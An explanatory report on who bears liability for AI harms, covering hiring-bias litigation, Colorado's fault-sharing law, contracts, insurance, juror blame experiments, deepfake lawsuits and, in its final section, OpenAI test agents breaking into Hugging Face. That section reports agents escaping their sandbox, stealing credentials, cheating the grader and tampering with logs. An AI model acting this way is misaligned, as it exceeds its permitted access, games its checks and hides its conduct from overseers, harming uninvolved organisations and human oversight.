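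On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age group. Applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison weakens individual claims, but it cannot show whether the features raised the rejection rate for older people. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert could not show that either, because the data handed over in the case contains no ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

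No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone or that Workday was in fact the employers' agent. If Lin breaks up the group, applicants would have to sue individually. Few would find that worthwhile, so a vendor could be liable in principle but seldom pay.

A ruling against Workday would not release the employers from liability. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that, since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

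### Colorado's rule for dividing fault

Colorado has passed a law for cases like Mobley's. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor approved on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 about jobs, housing, education, loans, insurance, health care and essential public services. It covers technology that uses personal data and materially influences such a decision, for example by scoring or ranking people.

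The state's earlier law, from 2024, never had a real test. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), a federal lawsuit challenged it on constitutional grounds, and enforcement stopped because a replacement was likely, without a ruling on those grounds. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that critics thought its duties would stifle innovation. The new law asks much less of companies in advance:

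| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Developers and deployers take reasonable care | Developers inform deployers, and deployers inform the people affected |
| Risk management | A programme and annual impact assessments | Neither |
| Discovered discrimination | Companies notify the attorney general | No such duty |
| After an unfavourable decision | Not the focus of the change | People can ask for human review, where commercially reasonable |
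| Sharing of fault | No comparable rule | Fault follows each company's relative share |

The rule on fault, section 6-1-1707, covers claims under Colorado's discrimination laws. Suppose an applicant wins $100,000 because a ranking tool scored older people lower. The court finds the employer 70% at fault, because it set the tool to favour recent graduates, and the vendor 30%, because it had never tested the tool for age bias. The employer owes $70,000 and the vendor $30,000. The new law does not create joint and several liability, so if the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant loses $30,000 unless some existing rule makes the employer pay it.

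A developer is liable under this section only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. Workday sells tools for sorting applicants, so it could hardly deny that an employer who sorts applicants with them is using them as intended. But if a small employer pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five, the chatbot's developer can say that it never offered the chatbot for hiring, and the employer alone will be liable. As under the EU AI Act, the supplier's description of its product can determine how much responsibility the supplier bears. But Colorado also considers how the developer marketed and configured the product, so a prohibition in the small print would not protect a developer that advertised the product to recruiters.

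The law does not let either company escape its share by contract. A clause is void if it makes a vendor cover damages for an employer's own discrimination, or the reverse. The law makes an exception when a developer gave the deployer the required information and the deployer used the tool for an unintended purpose. Companies may still insure themselves.

The law doesn't give anyone a new right to sue, either. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to inform people and offer review, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation first. The law also doesn't help people like Moffatt or the father, who received wrong information rather than a discriminatory decision.

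### How contracts move the cost

Outside Colorado's rule, companies are mostly free to decide between themselves who bears a loss. Nguyen and colleagues note that a developer and a deployer that are both corporations can settle this in their contract beforehand or negotiate it after the harm. Such contracts mostly rely on three kinds of clause. In a disclaimer, the developer states that it does not promise accurate output. A liability cap limits what the developer owes if it breaks the contract anyway. An indemnity obliges one company to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other.

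In the pharmacy case, suppose the chain paid the laboratory £40,000 in fees over the past year and now owes the father £100,000. If the contract caps the laboratory's liability at a year's fees, the chain can recover at most £40,000. If the contract also disclaims accuracy, the chain may recover nothing, because a wrong dose would not breach any promise.

Large developers have used similar terms. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 and Anthropic's commercial terms of January 2024 both generally capped liability at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months and disclaimed any warranty that output would be accurate. For consumers, OpenAI set the limit at the greater of 12 months' fees or $100. Developers revise their terms often and large customers can negotiate their own, so a deployer can only be sure of its terms by reading the version it signed.

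Developers have been far more generous about copyright. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any resulting judgment, if the customers had used the built-in filters. OpenAI made a similar promise that November, and Anthropic's January 2024 terms covered both output and training data.

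| Developer | Copyright claims against a business customer | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, September 2023 | Defends the customer and pays | The customer kept the filters on and did not try to infringe |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Defends the customer and pays | The customer did not ignore safety features or have reason to know the output infringed |
| Anthropic, January 2024 | Defends the customer and pays | The customer paid for the service and used it within the terms |

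None of these promises would help the pharmacy chain, because they cover copyright claims, not injuries from a wrong dose. Copyright was the risk that made corporate customers hesitate to buy, and developers were already fighting copyright owners over their training data, so they could cover their customers at a modest extra cost. Injuries depend more on what each deployer does with the model, which gives developers a defensible reason not to cover them. But this also leaves the deployer to pay for injuries caused by the model itself.

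An indemnity can also require the deployer to cover the developer. OpenAI's 2023 business terms required customers to cover claims against OpenAI that arose from the customers' own applications. Under a term like that, the father could sue the laboratory and win, and the laboratory could then recover the money from the chain. Where such terms hold, the deployer pays for harm that the developer could have prevented more cheaply, and the developer has less reason to prevent it.

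Businesses use terms with their customers too. JPMorgan Chase's warning about customers who give an agent their login details concerns agents that customers bring to the bank, not an agent the bank offers. ActuIA reports that the bank is also blocking agents that log in this way. American law partly supports leaving the losses with the customer. A federal regulation limits what consumers lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, but a transfer generally does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access. An agent is not a person, though the company operating it may be, and a court could have to decide whether giving a password to software counts. The bank's terms cannot remove any protection the regulation gives.

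### Why the contract does not bind the victim

The father never agreed to the contract between the chain and the laboratory. A contract can give an outsider a benefit, but it generally cannot take away the outsider's rights, because the outsider accepted nothing in return and had no chance to object. If the father has a valid claim against the laboratory for £100,000, he can collect all of it. The contract's £40,000 cap limits only what the laboratory owes the chain, which affects how the two companies divide the loss.

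An indemnity also leaves the father's claim unchanged. If the chain has promised to cover the laboratory's losses and then goes bankrupt, the laboratory must still pay the father and bear the loss itself. This gives the laboratory a reason to check whether its customers can pay, which is one way a contract between two companies might make outsiders safer.

The contract can still matter to the father indirectly. If it requires the chain to check every dosage answer against its leaflets, the laboratory may argue that it reasonably left the checking to the chain. A court might accept this when deciding whether the laboratory was careless. The clause would then be evidence of who took on which task, but it would not bind the father.

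The daughter is in a weaker position than her father because she probably accepted the chain's terms when she opened the assistant. But English law does not let a business use its terms to exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. If she had lost only money, the chain could have tried to rely on a fair and prominent term, as Air Canada might have done if it had put its own terms in evidence.

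### What insurance covers

A business that cannot pass the cost to its supplier may be able to claim on its insurance. Most companies hold general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Older policies seldom mention AI. If a chatbot's advice led to an overdose, a pharmacy chain with such a policy could reasonably claim for it, because the policy covers injuries whether the advice came from a pharmacist or a chatbot.

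Insurers have begun to limit cover for harm involving AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI, while a narrower one removes only defamation and similar harms. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professional firms. A deployer may discover such an exclusion only when it renews its policy or makes a claim.

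Insurers worry most that many customers could suffer the same failure at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 pharmacies, each with a 1% chance a year of a £100,000 claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totalling £1 million, and will rarely see many more. If all the pharmacies use one model and one faulty revision would harm a patient at each, the average is still £1 million a year. But there are no claims in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year there are 1,000, costing £100 million. The insurer has to hold enough capital for that year, so it must charge more or refuse the risk.

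Some insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 a company called Armilla began to offer policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla first assesses the tool to set the expected level of performance. If a chatbot answered 95% of test questions correctly and later fell to 85%, the policy could pay. If the chatbot stayed at 95% and one of its remaining errors put a patient in hospital, the policy might not pay. This cover suits a deployer worried that its supplier will change the model without telling it, but it leaves out the errors a tool makes while performing as expected. Moffatt was harmed by such an error if the chatbot was working as well as it ever had.

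The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, ties insurance for AI agents to an audit against a published standard. An insurer that accepts a lax audit risks its own money, so it has a stronger reason to insist on a thorough audit than an auditor who only collects a fee. This incentive works less well if insurers compete for customers by asking fewer questions, or if they have too few past claims to know which precautions reduce losses.

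Voluntary insurance does little about the judgment-proof problem, in which a business lacks the assets to pay the damages it owes. That problem is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory, as most countries do for drivers. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and require them to hold insurance. It suggested capping compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. The Commission included neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance in the AI Liability Directive that it proposed and later withdrew.

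Requiring businesses to insure their AI systems would work only if insurers were willing to sell the cover. If insurers excluded chatbots, a small firm required to insure its chatbot would have to shut it down. That might be right for a careless firm, but careful firms would have to do the same. A legislature could avoid this by limiting the required cover to an amount insurers can bear and having an industry fund or the state pay for losses above it. The fund would need to charge riskier companies more, or safer companies would be paying for the riskier ones' accidents.

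## When does blame fall on the user or the victim?

A company facing a claim can try to pay less by blaming the user or the victim. In the pharmacy case, the chain could argue that the daughter should have asked a pharmacist, or that her father should have read the packet. Most American states would reduce his award by his share of the fault, a rule called comparative negligence. Juries often set the shares, so the award can depend on how jurors assign blame when a machine seems partly at fault.

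### Where mock jurors moved the blame

In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment with 199 mock jurors in the United States, whom they recruited through Prolific. Each participant judged two of four invented cases. In all of them someone lost $100,000 and sued both the company behind an AI system and the person who had used it:

- **Fake kidnapping:** a fan cloned an influencer's voice and posted the recordings online, and a scammer used one to trick her husband into paying a ransom.
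- **Weight-loss plan:** a man gave his friend an AI diet that carried a warning about kidney disease, then added his own advice to fast, which damaged the friend's kidneys.
- **Leaked manuscript:** an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI tool. The company trained its model on the upload, and the model later reproduced long passages for strangers.
- **Data loss:** a restaurant owner asked an AI agent to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbouring shop's records from the server they shared.

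Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, participants learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money and could change their verdicts again.

About 36% of participants gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. One participant put most of the blame for the lost data on the agent because it had deleted the files without checking with anyone. Participants' ratings of how well AI can plan or feel pain correlated at most weakly with how much they blamed the system.

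In 97 verdicts, these participants had to reassign the AI's share of the blame. If the company should take over the whole share, as an employer takes over an employee's, participants moved some of it to the wrong party in 71 verdicts, or 73%. The user alone received extra blame in 31 verdicts, the victim alone in 23, and both in 17. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the person who absorbs the blame may be the one who was hurt.

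Under a more lenient standard, all three parties take on the AI's share of the blame in proportion to their own fault, which is how American courts often treat a bankrupt defendant's share. Under this standard, blame still shifted to the user or the victim in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%), excluding two that had blamed only the AI. This lower figure is safer to rely on because the higher one assumes that a company should answer for everything its system does, a view to which Nguyen and colleagues do not fully commit.

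One participant's verdict in the manuscript case shows how the shift in blame can harm a victim. The author had emailed his novel as an ordinary file, although his publisher had advised him to consider a view-only link.

| Division of fault | Author | Company | Editor | AI system | Author's award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| If the company had absorbed the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
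| If all three had absorbed it in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – | $88,200 |
| Second verdict | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

The author recovers $15,000 less than he would have if the company had absorbed the AI's share, although the facts of the case are the same. The company's own share also falls from 40% to 30%, so taking the AI off the list makes the company look less responsible. A few states deny compensation to any victim who is even slightly at fault, and there the author would get nothing under any of these divisions.

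### Would joint and several liability help?

The author loses more if the editor has no money. Under proportionate liability, he would collect only the company's $30,000, compared with $55,000 if the company had absorbed the AI's share. Under joint and several liability, he could collect the full $75,000 from the company. Nguyen and colleagues argue for this rule largely because users are usually poorer than companies. They point out that Nevada and Oregon, which generally use proportionate liability, make an exception for some kinds of pollution. But the rule would not give the author back the other $15,000, and it would not help victims in the 23 verdicts where only they were assigned extra blame.

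Opponents might worry that jurors would invent a little fault for an innocent company so that the victim gets paid. The last phase tested this possibility, along with three other rules under which a small change in fault percentages can greatly change the payment. Participants seldom took advantage of these rules. They crossed the threshold that changes the payment in 10 of 258 verdicts, compared with 3 of 131 in a control group that learned only rules without such a threshold. One participant who had assigned 50% of the fault to the victim changed the figure to 49% after learning that 50% would leave the victim with nothing, and gave nearly the same explanation as before.

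Under joint and several liability, verdicts favourable to the victim rose by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5. The researchers also did not tell participants whether the user could pay, and jurors who suspect that a user can't may be more inclined to find fault with the company.

The experiment has other limits. All the participants had university degrees, and they read short summaries alone instead of hearing witnesses and arguing with eleven other jurors. Every participant went through the first two phases in the same order, so some may have changed their verdicts just because they had considered the case a second time. The researchers wrote the kidnapping and weight-loss cases so that the company had not contributed to the harm. About a quarter of the 97 verdicts came from those two cases, where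 it may have been reasonable to move the AI's share of the blame to a careless user. The results show that some people move blame this way, but they don't establish how often a real jury would.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Sometimes the user is the right person to blame. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a document in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. He saw nothing improper in using AI for help, but lawyers have a duty to make sure their filings are accurate.

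Judges have since lost patience with lawyers who plead ignorance. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who wrote that ignorance of AI's risks was "no longer an excuse", fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent the lawyer on a three-hour course. The judge still granted part of the lawyer's motion, so the client did not lose everything. Much of the harm falls on other people. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January that invented cases waste the opposing side's and the court's time and money, and may harm the reputation of judges whose names appear on fake opinions.

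The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such decisions. Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company, found 2,184 cases in it on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 around May 2025, so the total grew about seventeenfold in under a year and a half.

The total in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It isn't a count of punished lawyers, because some of those parties had no lawyer and some courts imposed no penalty. The growth suggests that small fines have not stopped people from relying on invented material, but it doesn't prove that sanctions are useless, because far more people now use AI to prepare legal documents.

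Holding the lawyer responsible is fair because checking citations is part of the job and looking up a case takes only minutes, while the AI company never sees the document before it reaches the court. One American state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

The same page cites research that found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of answers from specialist legal research tools. Those tools are older, and newer ones probably do better, though De Chiara and colleagues' model suggests that greater accuracy may lead lawyers to check less. A supplier that oversold its tool might owe the lawyer something under their contract, but that would not excuse the lawyer before the judge, who cares whether anyone checked the citations.

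### People who make sexual deepfakes

Under Hilbert's approach, a person who asks an AI system for a sexual image of a real woman without her consent bears heavy responsibility because they have the most specific intention of anyone involved. They may also be committing a crime, as Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, noted about deepfakes made with xAI's chatbot Grok.

xAI has gone further and sued some of its own users. In July 2026 it brought a claim against a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. It alleges that he used Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in breach of its terms of service, and that he engineered his prompts to defeat its safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that this is thought to be the first time an AI company has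 sued a user over what its own system produced. In August xAI sued an Arkansas photographer over sexual images allegedly made from his photographs of young clients. According to gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026), the company argues that he bears full legal responsibility.

If these allegations are true, both men deserve blame, but that doesn't clear xAI of responsibility. Any damages would go to the company, not to the children in the pictures. The children's rights do not depend on xAI's terms of service.

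### Song lyrics and the simple prompt

OpenAI also tried to pass responsibility to users in a German copyright case. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued the company over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), very simple prompts could make ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics, including the complete text of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific texts. According to the German broadcaster DW, it also argued that ChatGPT answers only when prompted, so any responsibility for the output lay more with the user than with the company.

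A regional court in Munich rejected both arguments on 11 November 2025. It found that the songs were too long and complex for ChatGPT to have produced them by coincidence. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court held OpenAI responsible because the company had chosen the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and designed the models' architecture. The prompts contributed little, so the models largely determined the content of the answers.

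The court left room for blaming users in other cases. According to a summary of the judgment by the law firm BananaIP, a user who provokes an infringing output can take control of it away from the company, but a simple prompt does not have this effect. A user who types "What are the words of this song?" has not provoked the output, though one who spends an hour disguising the request to get past a filter might have.

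Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA won an order to stop the copying, a right to information about it, and damages. GEMA lost its claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The judgment was not final when issued, and SUISA expected an appeal.

Copyright law differs from injury law, so the ruling would not decide the pharmacy case, but its reasoning about control fits that case well. The daughter asked an ordinary question about a dose, and her words did not determine the number of tablets in the answer.

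### The dispute over Grok's images

Sexual deepfakes are a harder test for the argument about control, because the user asks for the harm that follows. On or around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that users of his social network X could edit pictures posted there with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the next 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI limited the feature to paying users around 9 January, and X announced technical restrictions on 14 January.

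Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online abuse, thought these measures were inadequate and asked the Amsterdam District Court to intervene. The companies replied that they had strong safeguards and that the user makes the images, with Grok as a tool. The court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), dated 26 March, describes how Offlimits tested the safeguards days after the companies' lawyers had "categorically" denied that Grok could still make such images. The foundation uploaded a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing, and Grok produced it without checking whether he had consented.

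The judge ordered xAI to stop generating nonconsensual sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands, and to stop producing child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok while it breaks the order on undressing. Each of the three companies in the case faces a penalty of €100,000 a day for disobeying, up to €10 million.

The judge rejected the argument that Grok is only a tool, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent the images. But the judge did not decide whether xAI was liable for them alongside its users. A victim who wants compensation may therefore have to prove more, as with the German orders against false statements.

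In their defence, the companies also said that a perfect guarantee was technically impossible, yet insisted that Grok could not make child sexual abuse material. They had not tested prompts that mentioned children's ages, because the law prohibits making such material. If they could not test the feature safely, or make it safe enough, they could still have withdrawn it.

Other proceedings raise the question of compensation or punishment more directly:

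- In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato has sued xAI in the High Court. Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, describes the claim as a test of whether a developer is liable for sexualised images that its users generate.
- In California, women who say that Grok users made sexual deepfakes of them have proposed a class action. A federal judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.
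- On 23 November 2026 two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports their allegation that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed Grok. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), they also allege that Grok had a mode built for the purpose.

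If the states can prove that last allegation, it would matter more than how many users misbehaved. A company that builds and advertises a feature for making nude images has encouraged what its users did with it, whereas a company that only fails to stop misuse may have been careless.

Regulators have been slower than the Dutch judge. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) began on 12 January and was still open in mid-October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The case concerns X as a social network, and Ofcom has said that Britain's Online Safety Act has limitations when applied to chatbots.

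Minnesota law puts the duty on companies. Since 1 August 2026 the state has banned apps and websites that let people make sexualised images of others without consent, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). On 4 September a federal judge refused xAI's request to block the law, although the US Justice Department supported the company, as Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) objects that the law reaches beyond the "nudify" apps it was meant for. This is a real concern for general image editors, whose makers might remove legitimate features to avoid fines, but it is a weaker defence for a company that knows people are using its editor to make fake nude images of strangers.

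### What separates these cases

Whether the user deserves blame depends mostly on what they knew and whether they had a duty to check. Whether the company deserves blame depends mostly on how much it controlled the output and how easily it could have prevented it.

| User | Knowledge and duty | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who cites an invented case | Has a professional duty to check and can do so in minutes | Make inventions rarer, but not inspect what the lawyer files |
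| Person who requests a sexual deepfake | Knows what the image will show and that the person has not agreed | Refuse the request or withdraw the feature |
| Person who asks for song lyrics | May not know that the answer infringes copyright | Choose other training data or block known lyrics |
| Daughter who asks about a dose | Cannot tell that the answer is wrong | Check the answer against the leaflets |

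In the deepfake case, the user can be entirely to blame for wanting the image while the company is also to blame for supplying it, so these questions need separate answers. The ban on such systems that the EU added to its AI Act reflects this, since a provider can break it by leaving out reasonable safeguards, whatever the user intended.

A jury has more trouble separating the questions because its percentages of fault must add up to 100, so any share it assigns to a malicious user reduces someone else's. Joint and several liability would still let the victim collect from the company, but the exception that Nguyen and colleagues propose covers only unintentional harm, so it would not help a woman if someone deliberately made a deepfake of her. She may also have a right to have the image taken down, but that right doesn't determine who pays.

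Users who work hard to defeat a safeguard are the most difficult case. The Munich court's reasoning suggests that control can pass to them, and xAI says this happened in South Carolina. How much effort the user needed therefore matters. If an ordinary request would have produced the same images, as it did for Offlimits, the company's design explains them much better than the user's cunning does. The company holds the record of the conversation, which should show how hard the user had to work.

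The mock jurors were fairly good at weighing duty and ability. When two parties had each contributed to a harm by accident, the one with a greater duty or ability to prevent it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with about 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. The jurors were less reliable in deciding what to do with the machine's share. A judge might avoid this problem by telling jurors to treat a chatbot's answer as the company's own statement, as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*. In the pharmacy case, the wrong dose would then count as the chain's error, leaving no separate share to move onto the father.

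## Who answers when an AI agent acts against its instructions?

Unlike chatbots, AI agents take actions as well as give answers, and they may do things nobody requested. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Neither a user nor anyone at OpenAI had told them to do this. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems by themselves from start to finish.

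### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without the internet, and attack a practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses in its public products to see what the models could do without them. Most of the agents behind the break-in ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold.

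Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%). Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They shared discoveries with one another, reached the internet and looked for solutions on other companies' systems. Most had already obtained the hidden text by cheating, but they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it. The break-in therefore did not improve their scores.

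| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym but decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that an intruder had gained administrator control of an internal system, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
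| 10–13 July | Agents found Hugging Face login details that users had exposed online, and broke in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
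| 29 July | OpenAI shut down the last running version of the prototype's model family |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. An AI system for sorting security alerts flagged it, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, reported the attack to law enforcement and used an open model to reconstruct events from more than 17,000 logged actions. When OpenAI (2026) first admitted its involvement, it wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. That team was responding to an alert about OpenAI's network on 19 July, about a week after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

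According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications. They also used four accounts on other online services. The damage could have been much worse, since the agents had administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure.

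### What Hugging Face asked for

According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" on 25 July. He said he had asked OpenAI for the details of the hack, so that others could study them, and for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences. Delangue did not sue OpenAI. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) explains that he wanted complete records of what the models had done and treated the incident as a problem for the whole field. Some security researchers disagreed with him and blamed human error in setting up the test.

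At first OpenAI released little information about the incident. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, and the next day the company promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI researchers described the incident at a security conference on 5 August, and the company published the 37-page report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the report's most damaging content, the warnings that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

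Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate report on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging information and trying to tamper with logs to make their cheating look genuine. But the warnings in May, in June and on 5 July came before the period they examined.

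Bovens's definition of accountability requires a forum that can question the actor. In this case, the actor chose which week the forum would study. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. That would be closer to the aviation model, in which the airline does not set the limits of the inquiry.

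### The two lawsuits

On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, claimants can use it to enforce other statutes, and LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's law on unauthorised access to computers. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST objects to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST also alleges OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control.

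LASST first has to show that it may sue, because it was not the company that OpenAI's agents attacked. A private claimant under this law must have lost money or property. LASST argues that it had to divert work and resources to the incident. California's supreme court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, in a case brought by a doctors' association, provided that the organisation was pursuing an existing mission and did not spend the resources on the lawsuit itself.

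LASST wants an injunction, a court order controlling what OpenAI does in future. One part would bar OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without permission. This might not prevent a repeat of July, because OpenAI could obey it and still fail to notice what its agents were doing. The part about unfair practices that threaten serious harm could be more effective if a judge made it specific, for example by requiring OpenAI to monitor every test of a model that can hack.

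California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. His complaint alleges that they ignored warning signs, monitored their experiments inadequately and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua, he also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents in tests over 80 times, but told the public about only 27 of these cases.

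The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If this is accurate, the state knows how many incidents there were but little about how serious they were. The 53 or more undisclosed incidents could include other break-ins, or they could be mostly brief lapses that harmed nobody.

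OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Decoder's article partly supports this, since METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from several major developers. But a common failing can still be negligent. Judge Learned Hand held in 1932 that tugboat owners were at fault for lacking working radios, although few others in the business supplied them. The claim that OpenAI misled people is also not rebutted by showing that other labs have the same problem.

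The state seeks four remedies:

- orders to stop the alleged practices and end the public nuisance
- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant
- the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained
- the surrender of any profits from the violations

The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents counts as one violation by each defendant, the maximum is $400,000. If the court instead counts each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack, the maximum is $3.5 million. Both sums are small for OpenAI. But if the court counted each Californian who read a misleading statement about safety, a million readers would bring the maximum to $5 billion. The deception claim may therefore threaten OpenAI's finances more than the hacking claim does.

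The public nuisance claim has a different weakness. A public nuisance interferes with a right shared by a community or a large number of people, but a break-in at one company looks like a private wrong. The state can answer that millions of developers use Hugging Face and that the next target could be a hospital or a bank. The other 80 incidents are important because they could show a continuing danger to the public. If the claim succeeds, the court can order OpenAI to remove the danger before anyone else is harmed.

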